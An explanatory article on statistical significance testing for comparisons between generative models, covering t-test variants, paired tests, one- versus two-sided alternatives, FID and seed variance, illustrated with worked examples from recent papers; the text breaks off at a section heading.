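# Statistical significance testing of differences between generative models across many evaluation metrics

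## What a results table compares, and why chance matters

A generative model is a program that learns from existing text, images, molecules or other data and then produces new samples of the same kind. Researchers who propose a new model usually compare it with earlier ones, called baselines, in a results table. The table has a row for each model and a column for each metric, which is a rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. Bold type marks the best value in each column. Some tables add stars or p-values from a statistical test, usually one comparing the new model with the best baseline, to indicate that chance alone would rarely produce so large a lead.

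Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a table of this kind in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, DTO, steers an existing image model towards pictures that a scoring program rates highly. They tested it on 400 text prompts. The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the image models they steered. "Best of ten" means generating ten images and keeping the highest-rated one. DNO, ReNeg and DATE are earlier steering methods. All five metrics automatically score an image's appeal or its match with the prompt, and higher is better.

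| Method | HPSv2 | PickScore | CLIPScore | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 23.48 | 20.72 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 0.015 |
| Best of ten | 27.48 | 21.35 | 30.21 | 76.92 | 0.565 |
| DATE | 29.19 | 21.38 | 28.47 | 72.54 | 0.339 |
| ReNeg | 29.07 | 21.11 | 26.64 | 66.68 | 0.173 |
| DNO | 33.70 | 22.29 | 30.21 | 76.66 | 0.591 |
| DTO | **40.75** | **23.41** | **30.51** | **79.20** | **0.702** |
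| p-value, DTO against the best baseline | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The best baseline is DNO on HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, and best-of-ten on VQAScore; the two tie on CLIPScore. A p-value printed as 0.000 has been rounded from a value below 0.0005. DTO tries to raise the HPSv2 score, so the first column measures success at the method's own target, while the other four show whether the pictures improved in other respects.

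Stars are a more compact way to report significance. *Differentiable Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation* (2026) compares DIGER, a model that predicts a user's next purchase or visit by generating a code for it, with 12 baselines on two metrics and three datasets. A star marks a p-value below 0.05 against the strongest competitor. DIGER has stars in four of its six cells. The two without stars are for data from the review site Yelp, where DIGER leads on one metric by 0.0432 to 0.0426 and trails on the other by 0.0227 to 0.0231.

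Bold type in a results table shows only which number is largest. The recommender in *Is Serving-Time Language-Model Inference Necessary for Recommendation?* (2026) has the highest mean in all 12 combinations of dataset and metric, but the paper states that "bold entries do not denote significance".

How often papers go beyond comparing scores varies by field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that researchers rarely used statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 16% of the papers in that review used either tests or estimates of uncertainty. In research on predicting software defects, 46 of the 101 studies covered by *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) compared a p-value with a threshold.

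### Per-item and set-level metrics

A per-item metric scores each output or question separately and then averages the scores. Accuracy is the simplest case: each answer earns 1 or 0, and the mean is the share of correct answers. A judge's rating on a scale from 1 to 5 works the same way, and so does BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, as long as the researcher computes it sentence by sentence. (The common corpus version of BLEU pools the counts over the whole test set first, and is then no longer an average of sentence scores.)

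Because a per-item score is an average, a reader can often convert it back into a number of cases. One of DIGER's metrics, Recall@10, is the share of users whose actual next item appears among the model's ten suggestions. On a cosmetics dataset with 22,363 users, DIGER scores 0.0683 and the best baseline scores 0.0672. Each user has one test item, so the difference is about 25 users.

A set-level metric gives one number for a whole collection of outputs. The usual one for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better. The calculation starts by passing both sets through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network that turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features. Heusel and colleagues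 generated 50,000 images for this step. They then treated the features of each set as a multidimensional normal distribution, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe completely, and computed the distance between the two distributions:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^(1/2))

m₁ and m₂ are the average feature lists of the real and the generated images, and the first term is the squared straight-line distance between them. S₁ and S₂ are the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies within a set and which features rise and fall together. (S₁S₂)^(1/2) is a matrix square root, which gives S₁S₂ when multiplied by itself. Tr, the trace, sums a matrix's diagonal entries. When the two sets vary in exactly the same way, S₁ equals S₂ and the second term is zero.

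With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and the generated ones have mean 11 and standard deviation 2, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Half of that comes from the generated images varying too little. A per-item metric would miss this fault, since a model that repeatedly produced one excellent picture could still have a high average.

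The same change can therefore improve a model's score on one kind of metric and worsen it on the other. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) examined how the number of steps Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes to turn random noise into a picture affects its scores. More steps raised the ImageReward score, which rates pictures one at a time, but also raised FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Lee and Kim traced two-thirds of the FID increase to a single direction in the feature space, which they associate with simple composition. With more steps, the pictures drifted further towards single subjects and away from COCO's cluttered scenes.

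For significance testing, the important difference between metrics is how many scores each one gives. A per-item metric gives hundreds per model, and their spread gives an idea of how far the average might move by chance. FID gives only one number, because it is a property of the whole set of images and not of any single image, as Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) point out in *The FID Lottery*. Accordingly, Zhang and colleagues print p-values for their five per-item metrics but none for their FID values, which are 130.87 for DTO and 135.43 for the unmodified model. Error bars for FID have to be computed differently. *ORCA* (2026), a paper on text-to-image models, computes them for a per-item metric by resampling 2,212 scores of individual images. For FID, it resamples a pool of 30,000 image features and recomputes the distance each time.

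### Where chance enters

If a research group repeated its whole experiment, the numbers in its table would change, for three main reasons.

A benchmark contains only some of the questions or prompts it could have included, and a different selection might favor a different model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 across different selections of questions, so a lead of two is unremarkable.

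It would also have different outputs. Most generative models draw each output at random, and the draw is fixed by a sampling seed, the number that starts the random generator. Wang separates this randomness from the variation due to the choice of questions, using a standard identity. The total variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a score is the variance between questions plus the average variance within a question. If a model answers half the questions on a test correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the variance between questions is 0.16, the variance within each question is 0.09, and the total is 0.25. Asking every question many times and averaging the answers shrinks the 0.09 towards zero. The 0.16 remains, and only a larger set of questions reduces its effect on the final score.

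The last reason is that training is random. It starts from random initial weights and presents the examples in random order, and for many image models it adds random noise at every step. A training seed fixes these random choices. Dufour and colleagues trained the same image model repeatedly with different seeds and found that the resulting networks had different FIDs, so a table with one trained network per method compares just one of the networks each method could have produced.

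A p-value covers only the sources of chance that varied in the data behind it, and a reader who sees only "p < 0.05" cannot tell which sources those were. Zhang and colleagues used the same image model throughout and generated one image per prompt with the seed fixed at 42. Their 400 scores per method differ because the prompts differ and because each image is a single draw, so their p-values bear on whether a method's lead would hold on new prompts. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) computes its p-values from three seeds per method, which bear on whether a lead would hold if training were rerun. In its repeat experiments on Amazon data, the seeds vary only the last stage of training, and every run starts from the same partly trained model.

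For this reason, a conference checklist reproduced in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) includes an instruction for authors to state which factors of variability their error bars capture. The paper itself has no error bars, on the grounds that they are too expensive and "highly uncommon for our community".

### The vocabulary of testing

If a judge rates five images 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the mean is 4. The standard deviation describes how far individual scores typically lie from the mean. We square each score's distance from the mean, add the squares (here 6), divide by one less than the number of scores (6/4 = 1.5), and take the square root, which gives 1.22.

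The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean. It is the standard deviation that the mean would have over repetitions of the experiment. When the scores are independent, its estimate is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, which here is 1.22/√5, or 0.55. With 500 images and the same spread, it would be 0.055. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The same formula gives DIGER's Recall@10 score of 0.0683 a standard error of about 0.0017, which is larger than its lead of 0.0011. The lead could still be statistically significant, because both models made suggestions for the same users, and a paired t-test can take this into account.

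Suppose a judge compares two models on 20 prompts and prefers the new model's output on 15 of them. The null hypothesis is the statement that the test is designed to reject, usually that the two models have the same mean score. Here it is that each model is equally likely to win any given prompt. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. In this example, it is the probability that either model wins 15 or more prompts, which is 0.041.

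The significance level is the threshold below which the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. At the customary level of 0.05 the judge's result counts as significant, and at 0.01 it does not. A false positive is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. If 1,000 research groups each compared two equally good models with a test at level 0.05, about 50 would announce a difference. (In the 20-prompt example it would be about 41, since the number of wins moves in whole steps and the test cannot hit 5% exactly.)

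Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a given size exists. If the new model would win on 70% of all possible prompts, a test on 20 prompts at level 0.05 detects this only 42% of the time. With 100 prompts, the power is about 98%. When power is low, a result without a significance star is hard to interpret. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* reports that its new training method significantly beats its rivals in 28 of 60 comparisons on one recommender, and cautions that three seeds give the tests limited power. The tests may have missed real differences in either direction in the other 32 comparisons.

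### Fisher's evidence and Neyman and Pearson's decisions

These terms come from two theories that textbooks later merged. Ronald Fisher developed significance testing in the 1920s as a way to weigh evidence against a null hypothesis. He at first recommended comparing the result with a fixed threshold such as 0.05. According to *Do undergraduate psychology statistics textbooks make connections to their underlying epistemological basis?*, he came to prefer reporting the exact p-value so that readers could combine it with other evidence. His method needs no alternative hypothesis, so it does not include statistical power. Fisher also did not consider failing to reject the null hypothesis a reason to accept it.

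Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for making decisions. Before seeing any data, the researcher states an alternative hypothesis, sets the acceptable rate of false positives, and plans the experiment so that it will seldom miss a real difference. The researcher then accepts or rejects the null hypothesis depending on which side of the threshold the result falls. This procedure is designed to keep the error rate low over many decisions. With a threshold of 0.05, p-values of 0.04 and 0.0004 lead to the same decision.

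Perezgonzalez (2015), in *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, calls the usual modern practice an incongruent combination of Fisher's theory and Neyman and Pearson's, and tables of model scores often follow it. Zhang and colleagues print p-values to three decimals, as Fisher would have wanted, and put those below 0.05 in bold, as a decision rule would require. Of their 50 comparisons, 44 fall below 0.05. For the other six, they write that DTO "still maintains competitive performance with a p-value less than 0.7". A p-value that large is not evidence of competitive performance under either theory. Krishnamachari (2026) explains in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that a large p-value is only an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis. Under Neyman and Pearson's rule, accepting that two methods perform alike would be justified only if the test had high power to detect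 a difference that matters, and the p-values alone do not show whether it did.

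## How a t-test compares a model with its best baseline

A t-test divides the difference between two mean scores by its estimated standard error. If a new model leads by 3 points and the standard error is 1 point, t is 3.

If researchers knew the standard error, they could get the p-value for this t from the normal distribution. In practice they estimate it from the same scores, and a few scores can lie close together by chance, which makes the estimate too small and t too large. William Gosset, who published as "Student", accounted for this in 1908 with the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The tails are heavier when there are fewer degrees of freedom, the number of independent deviations used to estimate the spread. Ten scores have nine degrees of freedom, because their deviations from their mean sum to zero, so any nine determine the tenth. For a two-sided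 p-value of 0.05, t must reach 4.30 with 2 degrees of freedom, 2.26 with 9, and 1.96 with 1,000.

Four versions of the test are common. *T Test*, a manual page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the formulas for all of them. Below, x̄ is a mean score, s is a standard deviation and n is a number of scores. Subscript 1 refers to the new model and subscript 2 to the baseline.

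| Test | t | Degrees of freedom | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sample | (x̄ − μ₀) / (s/√n) | n − 1 | The new model's mean equals a fixed number, μ₀ |
| Student's two-sample | (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / (sₚ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) | n₁ + n₂ − 2 | The two models have equal means |
| Welch's | (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(a + b) | (a + b)² / (a²/(n₁ − 1) + b²/(n₂ − 1)) | The two models have equal means |
| Paired | d̄ / (w/√n) | n − 1 | The mean difference within pairs is zero |

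In Student's test, sₚ is the pooled standard deviation, the square root of ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2). In Welch's test, a is s₁²/n₁ and b is s₂²/n₂. In the paired test, d̄ and w are the mean and standard deviation of the differences within pairs, and n is the number of pairs.

All four tests assume independent observations (or independent pairs), and the p-values can be badly wrong when that assumption fails. They also assume that the mean scores follow a normal distribution. This is usually safe with hundreds of per-item scores, since averages of many independent values are close to normal even when the values are only ones and zeros. With three training runs, the scores themselves have to be roughly normal, and three scores are too few to check whether they are. Student's two-sample test also assumes that both models' scores have the same variance.

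### Treating the baseline as a fixed number

A researcher who has several runs of the new model but only one score for the baseline can use the one-sample t-test. *RealGuard* (2026) uses it to compare a new safety filter for language models with an earlier one called GuardReasoner. The metric is F1, which combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Over three training runs, the smallest version of the new filter beats GuardReasoner's 81.67 by an average of 1.21 points. The standard error is about 0.096, so t is 12.63. With only two degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is 0.0062, whereas the normal distribution would have given about 10⁻³⁶.

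*RealGuard* states that its tests assume independent, normally distributed scores and treat GuardReasoner's score as a fixed reference. Treating that score as fixed matters most in the next example, where the lead is smaller relative to the variation between runs.

*Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis* (Koa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces VTA, a system that forecasts stock prices. It combines a language model, which reasons in words about recent price movements, with a model that forecasts the numbers. The paper compares VTA with 16 baselines on two metrics. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between the forecast and actual prices, after rescaling, and mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance. Lower is better for both. The best baseline is CALF, another forecaster that adapts a language model.

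For the significance tests, Koa and colleagues ran VTA ten times with different random seeds on StockNet, a dataset of 88 US stocks. VTA's mean MSE was 0.06661, with a standard deviation of 0.00054. CALF's score was 0.06737. The calculation is:

standard error = 0.00054/√10 = 0.000171

t = (0.06661 − 0.06737)/0.000171 = −4.45

The paper prints −4.42, and rounding accounts for the gap. With nine degrees of freedom the one-sided p-value is 0.00083. For MAE, VTA's mean is 0.17081 with a standard deviation of 0.00047, against 0.17380 for CALF. That gives t = −20.04 and a p-value of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. (The main results table shows VTA's best run of the ten, with an MSE of 0.0659, and therefore a larger lead than these means do.)

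The standard error of 0.000171 describes only the uncertainty in VTA's mean. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for that mean is 0.0662 to 0.0670, which excludes 0.06737. The test therefore gives good evidence that VTA's average MSE is below 0.06737. It does not test whether VTA's average is below CALF's, unless 0.06737 is CALF's average.

### One-sided and two-sided alternatives

Koa and colleagues used a one-sided test, with the alternative hypothesis that VTA's errors are lower than CALF's. The null hypothesis is that VTA's errors are equal or higher, and only a t far below zero is evidence against it. In a two-sided test, the alternative is that the errors differ in either direction, so a t far above zero is also evidence against the null of equal errors. When the result is in the predicted direction, the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided one. VTA's p-value of 0.00083 for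 MSE would become about 0.0017, which is still significant at 0.05. The choice of test affects significance only near the threshold. With nine degrees of freedom, a t between −2.26 and −1.83 is significant at 0.05 in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one.

A one-sided test cannot detect a difference in the other direction. An example from NIST compares the mean of 50 random numbers, −0.008, with a fixed value of 0.3. The two-sided p-value is 0.0036. A one-sided test for a mean below 0.3 gives a p-value of 0.0018, and one for a mean above 0.3 gives 0.998.

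A researcher who uses a one-sided t-test has to choose its direction before seeing the scores. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) compares models with one-sided tests and states that, when the p-value is below 0.05, it rejects the null hypothesis "at least as high" if t is negative and "at most as high" if t is positive. When two models are equally good, this rule gives a 5% chance of a false positive in each direction, or 10% in total. A two-sided test at 0.05 keeps the total at 5%.

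A one-sided test is defensible if it is chosen in advance and the paper would report only an improvement. Readers comparing p-values across papers need to know whether each test is one-sided or two-sided.

### When the baseline varies too

CALF also depends on random choices during training, so another run would probably have a somewhat different MSE. Koa and colleagues describe ten runs for VTA but give no spread for CALF. To see how much this could matter, we assume that CALF's score varies from run to run exactly as much as VTA's.

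With n runs of VTA and m runs of CALF, the standard error of the difference is s√(1/n + 1/m). If 0.06737 comes from a single run, the standard error is 0.00054 × √1.1 = 0.000566, more than three times the published one. The table leaves out the minus signs, and all p-values are one-sided.

| Assumption about CALF's score | MSE: t | MSE: p | MAE: t | MAE: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number, as published | 4.42 | 0.00083 | 20.04 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
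| One run, with VTA's spread | 1.34 | 0.11 | 6.07 | 0.0001 |
| The mean of ten runs, with VTA's spread | 3.15 | 0.003 | 14.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With a single baseline run, the MSE result is no longer significant. CALF's 0.06737 is only 1.4 standard deviations above VTA's mean, and an eleventh run of VTA itself would have about an 11% chance of doing at least that badly. The MAE result survives easily, because CALF's MAE is more than six standard deviations above VTA's mean. (With ten baseline runs, the MAE p-value is even smaller than the published one, although t is lower. The two samples together have 18 degrees of freedom instead of nine, and the tails of the t-distribution are thinner.)

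More runs of VTA would not make the MSE difference significant. In the one-sample test, t grows with the square root of the number of runs. But if the test treats the baseline as a single run, t levels off near the difference divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.00076/0.00054, or 1.41. Even if we knew VTA's mean and standard deviation exactly, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.08. Extra runs of CALF, the baseline, would help much more.

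With one CALF run, the MSE difference is significant if CALF's standard deviation is less than about 70% of VTA's, and the MAE difference is significant if it is less than about 3.5 times VTA's.

If the baseline was run only once and its scores vary as much as the model's, a one-sample t-test on n model runs can be corrected by dividing t by √(n + 1). *RealGuard* has three runs, so its t-values are halved. The two-sided p-values for its three model sizes rise from between 0.004 and 0.006 to between 0.016 and 0.024. Its leads therefore remain significant at the 0.05 level, before any correction for running three tests.

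The comparison is harder still when both models have only one run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calculates how large a lead must then be to count as significant. (Sparse autoencoders are networks that break another network's internal activity into simpler features.) The difference between two single runs has twice the variance of one run, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large. The paper estimates each metric's standard deviation from five repeats, which leaves four degrees of freedom and gives a critical t value of 2.78. A lead must therefore exceed 2.78 × √2, or about 3.9, standard deviations. On one benchmark this is 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 there does not show that either model is better.

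### Student's and Welch's tests for repeated runs

If both models have several runs, researchers can estimate the baseline's spread from its own scores. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) tests a change to Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks, with three runs of each version. A one-sided Student's t-test on these runs has four degrees of freedom. The largest experiments had only one run of each version, which leaves zero degrees of freedom, so the spread can't be estimated from the scores.

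Student's t-test combines both models' runs into one estimate of the spread. This makes good use of few runs if the two spreads are equal, but can give misleading results if they differ, particularly when the numbers of runs also differ. For example, with ten runs of a stable new model and three of an erratic baseline, the stable runs dominate the pooled estimate, so the standard error is too small and false positives are too common.

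Welch's test estimates each model's variance separately, which reduces the degrees of freedom by an amount that depends on how unequal the two variances are. If CALF had ten runs with the same mean of 0.06737 but twice VTA's standard deviation, the standard error of the MSE difference would be 0.00038 and t would be 1.99. With 13.2 degrees of freedom instead of 18, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.034. The MSE result would lose significance once CALF's standard deviation passed about 2.3 times VTA's.

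When both models have the same number of runs, Student's and Welch's t-tests give the same t and differ only in the degrees of freedom. Welch's test therefore loses little power when the spreads are equal, and it is the safer default when a researcher has no reason to expect equal spreads.

### What pairing adds

Two models that answer the same questions tend to score poorly on the same ones. An unpaired test treats this shared difficulty as noise. A paired test removes much of it by using the difference between the two models' scores on each question.

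Wang compares this with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is better evidence of a difference between the students.

*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on describing time series in words, gives the formula for the variance of the difference on one item:

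variance of difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' item scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. It is 1 when the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose a new model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the baseline answers 780. The variances of their scores are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716. If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.3316/1000), or 0.0182. The lead of 0.02 would give t = 1.10 and a two-sided p-value of 0.27.

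Now suppose that the models answered the same questions, with their accuracies unchanged, and that their scores correlate at 0.7. The last term of the formula subtracts 0.2320 from the variance, leaving 0.0996. The standard error falls to 0.0100, t rises to 2.00, and the p-value is 0.045.

The counts behind that correlation show where the gain comes from:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
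| New model right | 740 | 60 |
| New model wrong | 40 | 160 |

The models score the same on 900 of the 1,000 questions, so the difference on each of those is zero. The evidence for a difference comes from the other 100, where one model scores higher on 60 and the other on 40.

McNemar's test uses only those 100 questions. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the test to compare a Yiddish language model with the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B at finding the dictionary forms of words. Under the null hypothesis, when exactly one model is right, it is equally likely to be either one. For our example, the p-value is the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, which is 0.057. The paired t-test, which uses a smooth approximation instead of this exact calculation, gave 0.045 for the same data. The two p-values fall on either side of 0.05, but both are so close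 to it that they only weakly support either conclusion.

A correlation of 0.7 is also fairly high. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference roughly equals the variance of a single model's scores. For two models of similar accuracy, this means a correlation of about 0.5. With that correlation, our example would give t = 1.55 and a p-value of 0.12, so the lead would not be significant even with pairing.

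The same arithmetic applies to DIGER, the recommender that suggested the right item to about 25 more users than its best baseline did, out of 22,363 in the cosmetics data. An unpaired test would give a t of 0.46. For a paired test over users to reach p = 0.05, the two models' scores would need a correlation of at least 0.94. This means that at most about 160 users could have received the right item from only one of the two models.

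Researchers can detect even smaller differences by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the scores. On the programming test HumanEval, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to reach a p-value of 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. In a comparison of two training methods on 500 software tasks, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. When Wang averaged each task's score over five successive saved versions of each model, the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

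A reader cannot apply a paired test to a table that gives only each model's mean and standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, its standard error, and the correlation of their scores. If both models have a standard error of 0.7 points and their scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 unpaired. The correlation has halved the variance. (One worked example in the paper puts the saving at a third for this correlation, but its own formula gives a half.)

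A paired t-test can also pair scores by rater instead of by question, which can remove the differences between strict and lenient raters. Koa and colleagues asked 25 finance professionals to rate explanations by VTA and two other models from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with paired t-tests. The p-value for VTA against GPT-4.1 mini was 0.028 for coherence and 0.077 for clarity.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) pairs runs by seed. For each of 50 seeds, it trains and tests two learning algorithms on the same split of the data. An unlucky split lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that effect. If the two runs share the seed number but not the data or anything else that affects the score, there is no shared effect to remove. Pairing then only reduces the degrees of freedom. With three runs per model, a paired test has two degrees of freedom and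 Student's test has four, so pairing raises the two-sided threshold for t from 2.78 to 4.30.

### The population behind the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is about the true means, not the scores in the table, which almost always differ a little. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* correctly defines its null hypothesis as a mean difference of zero, but describes it as "no significant difference in performance". Significance describes the result of a test, so it cannot be part of the hypothesis.

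A true mean is an average over a population, and the scores in the test determine which population. In the test of VTA, the ten scores come from ten seeds, so the population is all the runs that different seeds could produce on the same stocks and dates. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) defines the target of such a comparison as the expected improvement across training runs.

In a paired test over questions, the two trained models usually stay fixed and the questions vary. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite "super-population" of similar ones. The null hypothesis is then that the two models would have the same mean score over that population.

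A researcher may instead care only about the questions in the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, which announced a guide to evaluation statistics in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on those questions alone, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. The usual standard error is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The earlier model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. On a test of 1,000 questions, its standard error is 1.6 percentage points for generalized accuracy and 0.9 for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

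The choice of population can also change the result of a test on training methods. *IG-Search* (2026) trains a language model to use a search engine and compares its new training method with an earlier one, AutoRefine, on seven question-answering benchmarks with three seeds per method. Averaged over the seeds, the new method leads on every benchmark, by 0.009 to 0.046. The paper reports p < 0.01 from a paired t-test in which each benchmark is a pair. The published averages give t = 5.6 with six degrees of freedom and a two-sided p-value of about 0.0014.

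The test over benchmarks is not well suited to supporting *IG-Search*'s conclusion that the improvement is "not an artifact of seed variance". The same three trained models per method answered all seven benchmarks, so a lucky set of seeds could have raised all seven differences together. If those differences also varied little between benchmarks, the test would make the lead look more certain than it was.

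The published standard deviations allow a more direct test. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the new method scores 0.430 with a standard deviation of 0.005 across seeds, and AutoRefine scores 0.405 with a standard deviation of 0.008. Welch's test gives t = 4.6 with 3.4 degrees of freedom and a two-sided p-value of about 0.015. This supports the paper's conclusion about seeds, although the p-value is ten times as large as the paper's. The result applies to these seven benchmarks. The paper's own test would extend to other benchmarks only if the seven were a fair sample of them.

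### What a rejection means

Rejecting the null hypothesis of a two-sided test means concluding that the mean difference is not zero, for the population that the data represent and under the test's assumptions. A one-sided rejection also gives the direction of the difference. Neither result establishes that the difference is large. In the example with 1,000 shared questions, the paired test is significant at 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 0.04 to 4 percentage points. A lead of 0.04 points would be worth nothing to most users. VTA's average lead over CALF is 1.1% of CALF's MSE and 1.7% of its MAE, and whether that matters depends on what an investor could do with it.

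Rejecting the null hypothesis on one dataset does not show that the model is better on others. Koa and colleagues also tested VTA on forecasts of influenza-like illness, where its MSE was 1.4366. TimesNet, a baseline that VTA beat on stock prices, had a lower MSE of 1.0795.

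## What counts as one independent observation

A t-test divides a difference by its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of n, the number of independent observations. If a researcher copied each score 100 times and counted the copies, t would rise about tenfold without any new evidence. Scores that share a trained network, a question or a random seed also partly duplicate each other, and counting them as independent is called pseudoreplication.

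Krishnamachari gives the example of a network simulation that records the delays of a million packets in a single run. All the packets share one network layout and one random seed, so n is 1 for a claim about how well a routing method works in general. A standard error based on a million packets is far too small for that claim.

The right n is the number of times the experiment independently repeated whatever the claim generalises over:

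| Claim | What n counts |
|---|---|
| This trained network produces better images than that one | Sets of images, one per sampling seed |
| This trained model answers such questions better than that one | Questions, or groups of related questions |
| This training method produces better models than that one | Training runs |
| This training method is better on datasets of this kind | Datasets |

The number of independent observations depends on the claim being tested. If one trained network generates ten sets of images, their scores count as ten observations of that network but only one of the method that trained it.

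### How much retraining changes FID

Dufour and colleagues measured how much this distinction matters for FID. They trained SiT-B/2, a medium-sized image model, 25 times on ImageNet, changing only the training seed. They then drew ten sets of 50,000 images from each network, using a different sampling seed for each set, and computed the FID of all 250 sets.

The mean FID was 34.74. The averages for individual networks ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with a standard deviation of 0.438. Among the ten image sets from a single network, the standard deviation was 0.137. Retraining the model therefore changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from it.

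If a researcher trains N networks and draws K sets of images from each, the variance of the average FID is:

variance = σ_T²/N + σ_S²/(NK)

σ_T is the standard deviation due to training and σ_S is the one due to sampling. With one network and one set of images, the published figures give a standard deviation of 0.457. Ten sets from the same network reduce it only to 0.438, and a million sets would leave it at 0.436. Ten networks with one set each bring it down to 0.14.

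To find out where the training variance comes from, Dufour and colleagues repeated the experiment while varying one source of randomness at a time:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Noise added to the images at each training step | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Order of the training examples | 0.221 |
| Only rounding differences between processors | 0.047 |

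If the three sources were independent, their combined standard deviation would be 0.50. It is actually 0.44, so their effects overlap. Rounding differences changed the networks' weights by 5 to 6% but hardly affected FID. Most of the 0.047 is probably sampling noise, which alone would produce about 0.038 in averages of ten sets.

In these results, varying only the noise, with the initial weights and the order of the examples fixed, captures 77% of the standard deviation (59% of the variance). A paper that reran training this way would report error bars too narrow for a claim about the whole recipe.

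A researcher also cannot avoid the problem by finding a good set of initial weights and reusing it. Dufour and colleagues tested ten sets of initial weights with each of 15 combinations of example order and training noise. The set with the best average result came first in only five of them.

### Larger models and lucky seeds

Larger models and longer training lower the average FID, and the standard deviation between runs falls roughly in proportion. Dufour and colleagues trained four sizes of SiT for up to 2 million steps, with 19 to 25 usable runs per size, and measured the standard deviation at 19 points during training. Across all 76 combinations of size and training length, it was between 0.7% and 2.1% of the mean FID, with a median of 1.3%. At the end of training, it was 1.4% for the largest model and 0.7% for the smallest.

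FID improves slowly late in training, so a spread of 1 or 2% between runs can correspond to a large difference in training steps. For the largest model, the luckiest run took 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. For the two smaller sizes, the unluckiest run needed 1.25 times as many steps as the luckiest. A paper that compared one lucky run with one unlucky run could therefore report a substantial speed-up from a method that has no effect.

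The paper recommends reporting error bars over several training runs. For comparisons of single runs, it calls gaps below about 1.3% or 2% of FID inconclusive, but elsewhere advises against reporting gaps below 3 to 4% as real without more runs. The 3 to 4% threshold is the right one for a test at the 0.05 level. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.3%, or 1.8%, so a gap must exceed about 3.6% to be significant. Two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 1.3% about 48% of the time, and by more than 2% about 28% of the time.

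All these figures come from one model family, one training objective and one dataset. Dufour and colleagues describe the 1.3% as a calibration target for that combination, and text-to-image models or other datasets may have a different spread. The estimate is rough even for SiT-B/2, because 25 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.61 for the standard deviation.

### A t-test between two runs of the same recipe

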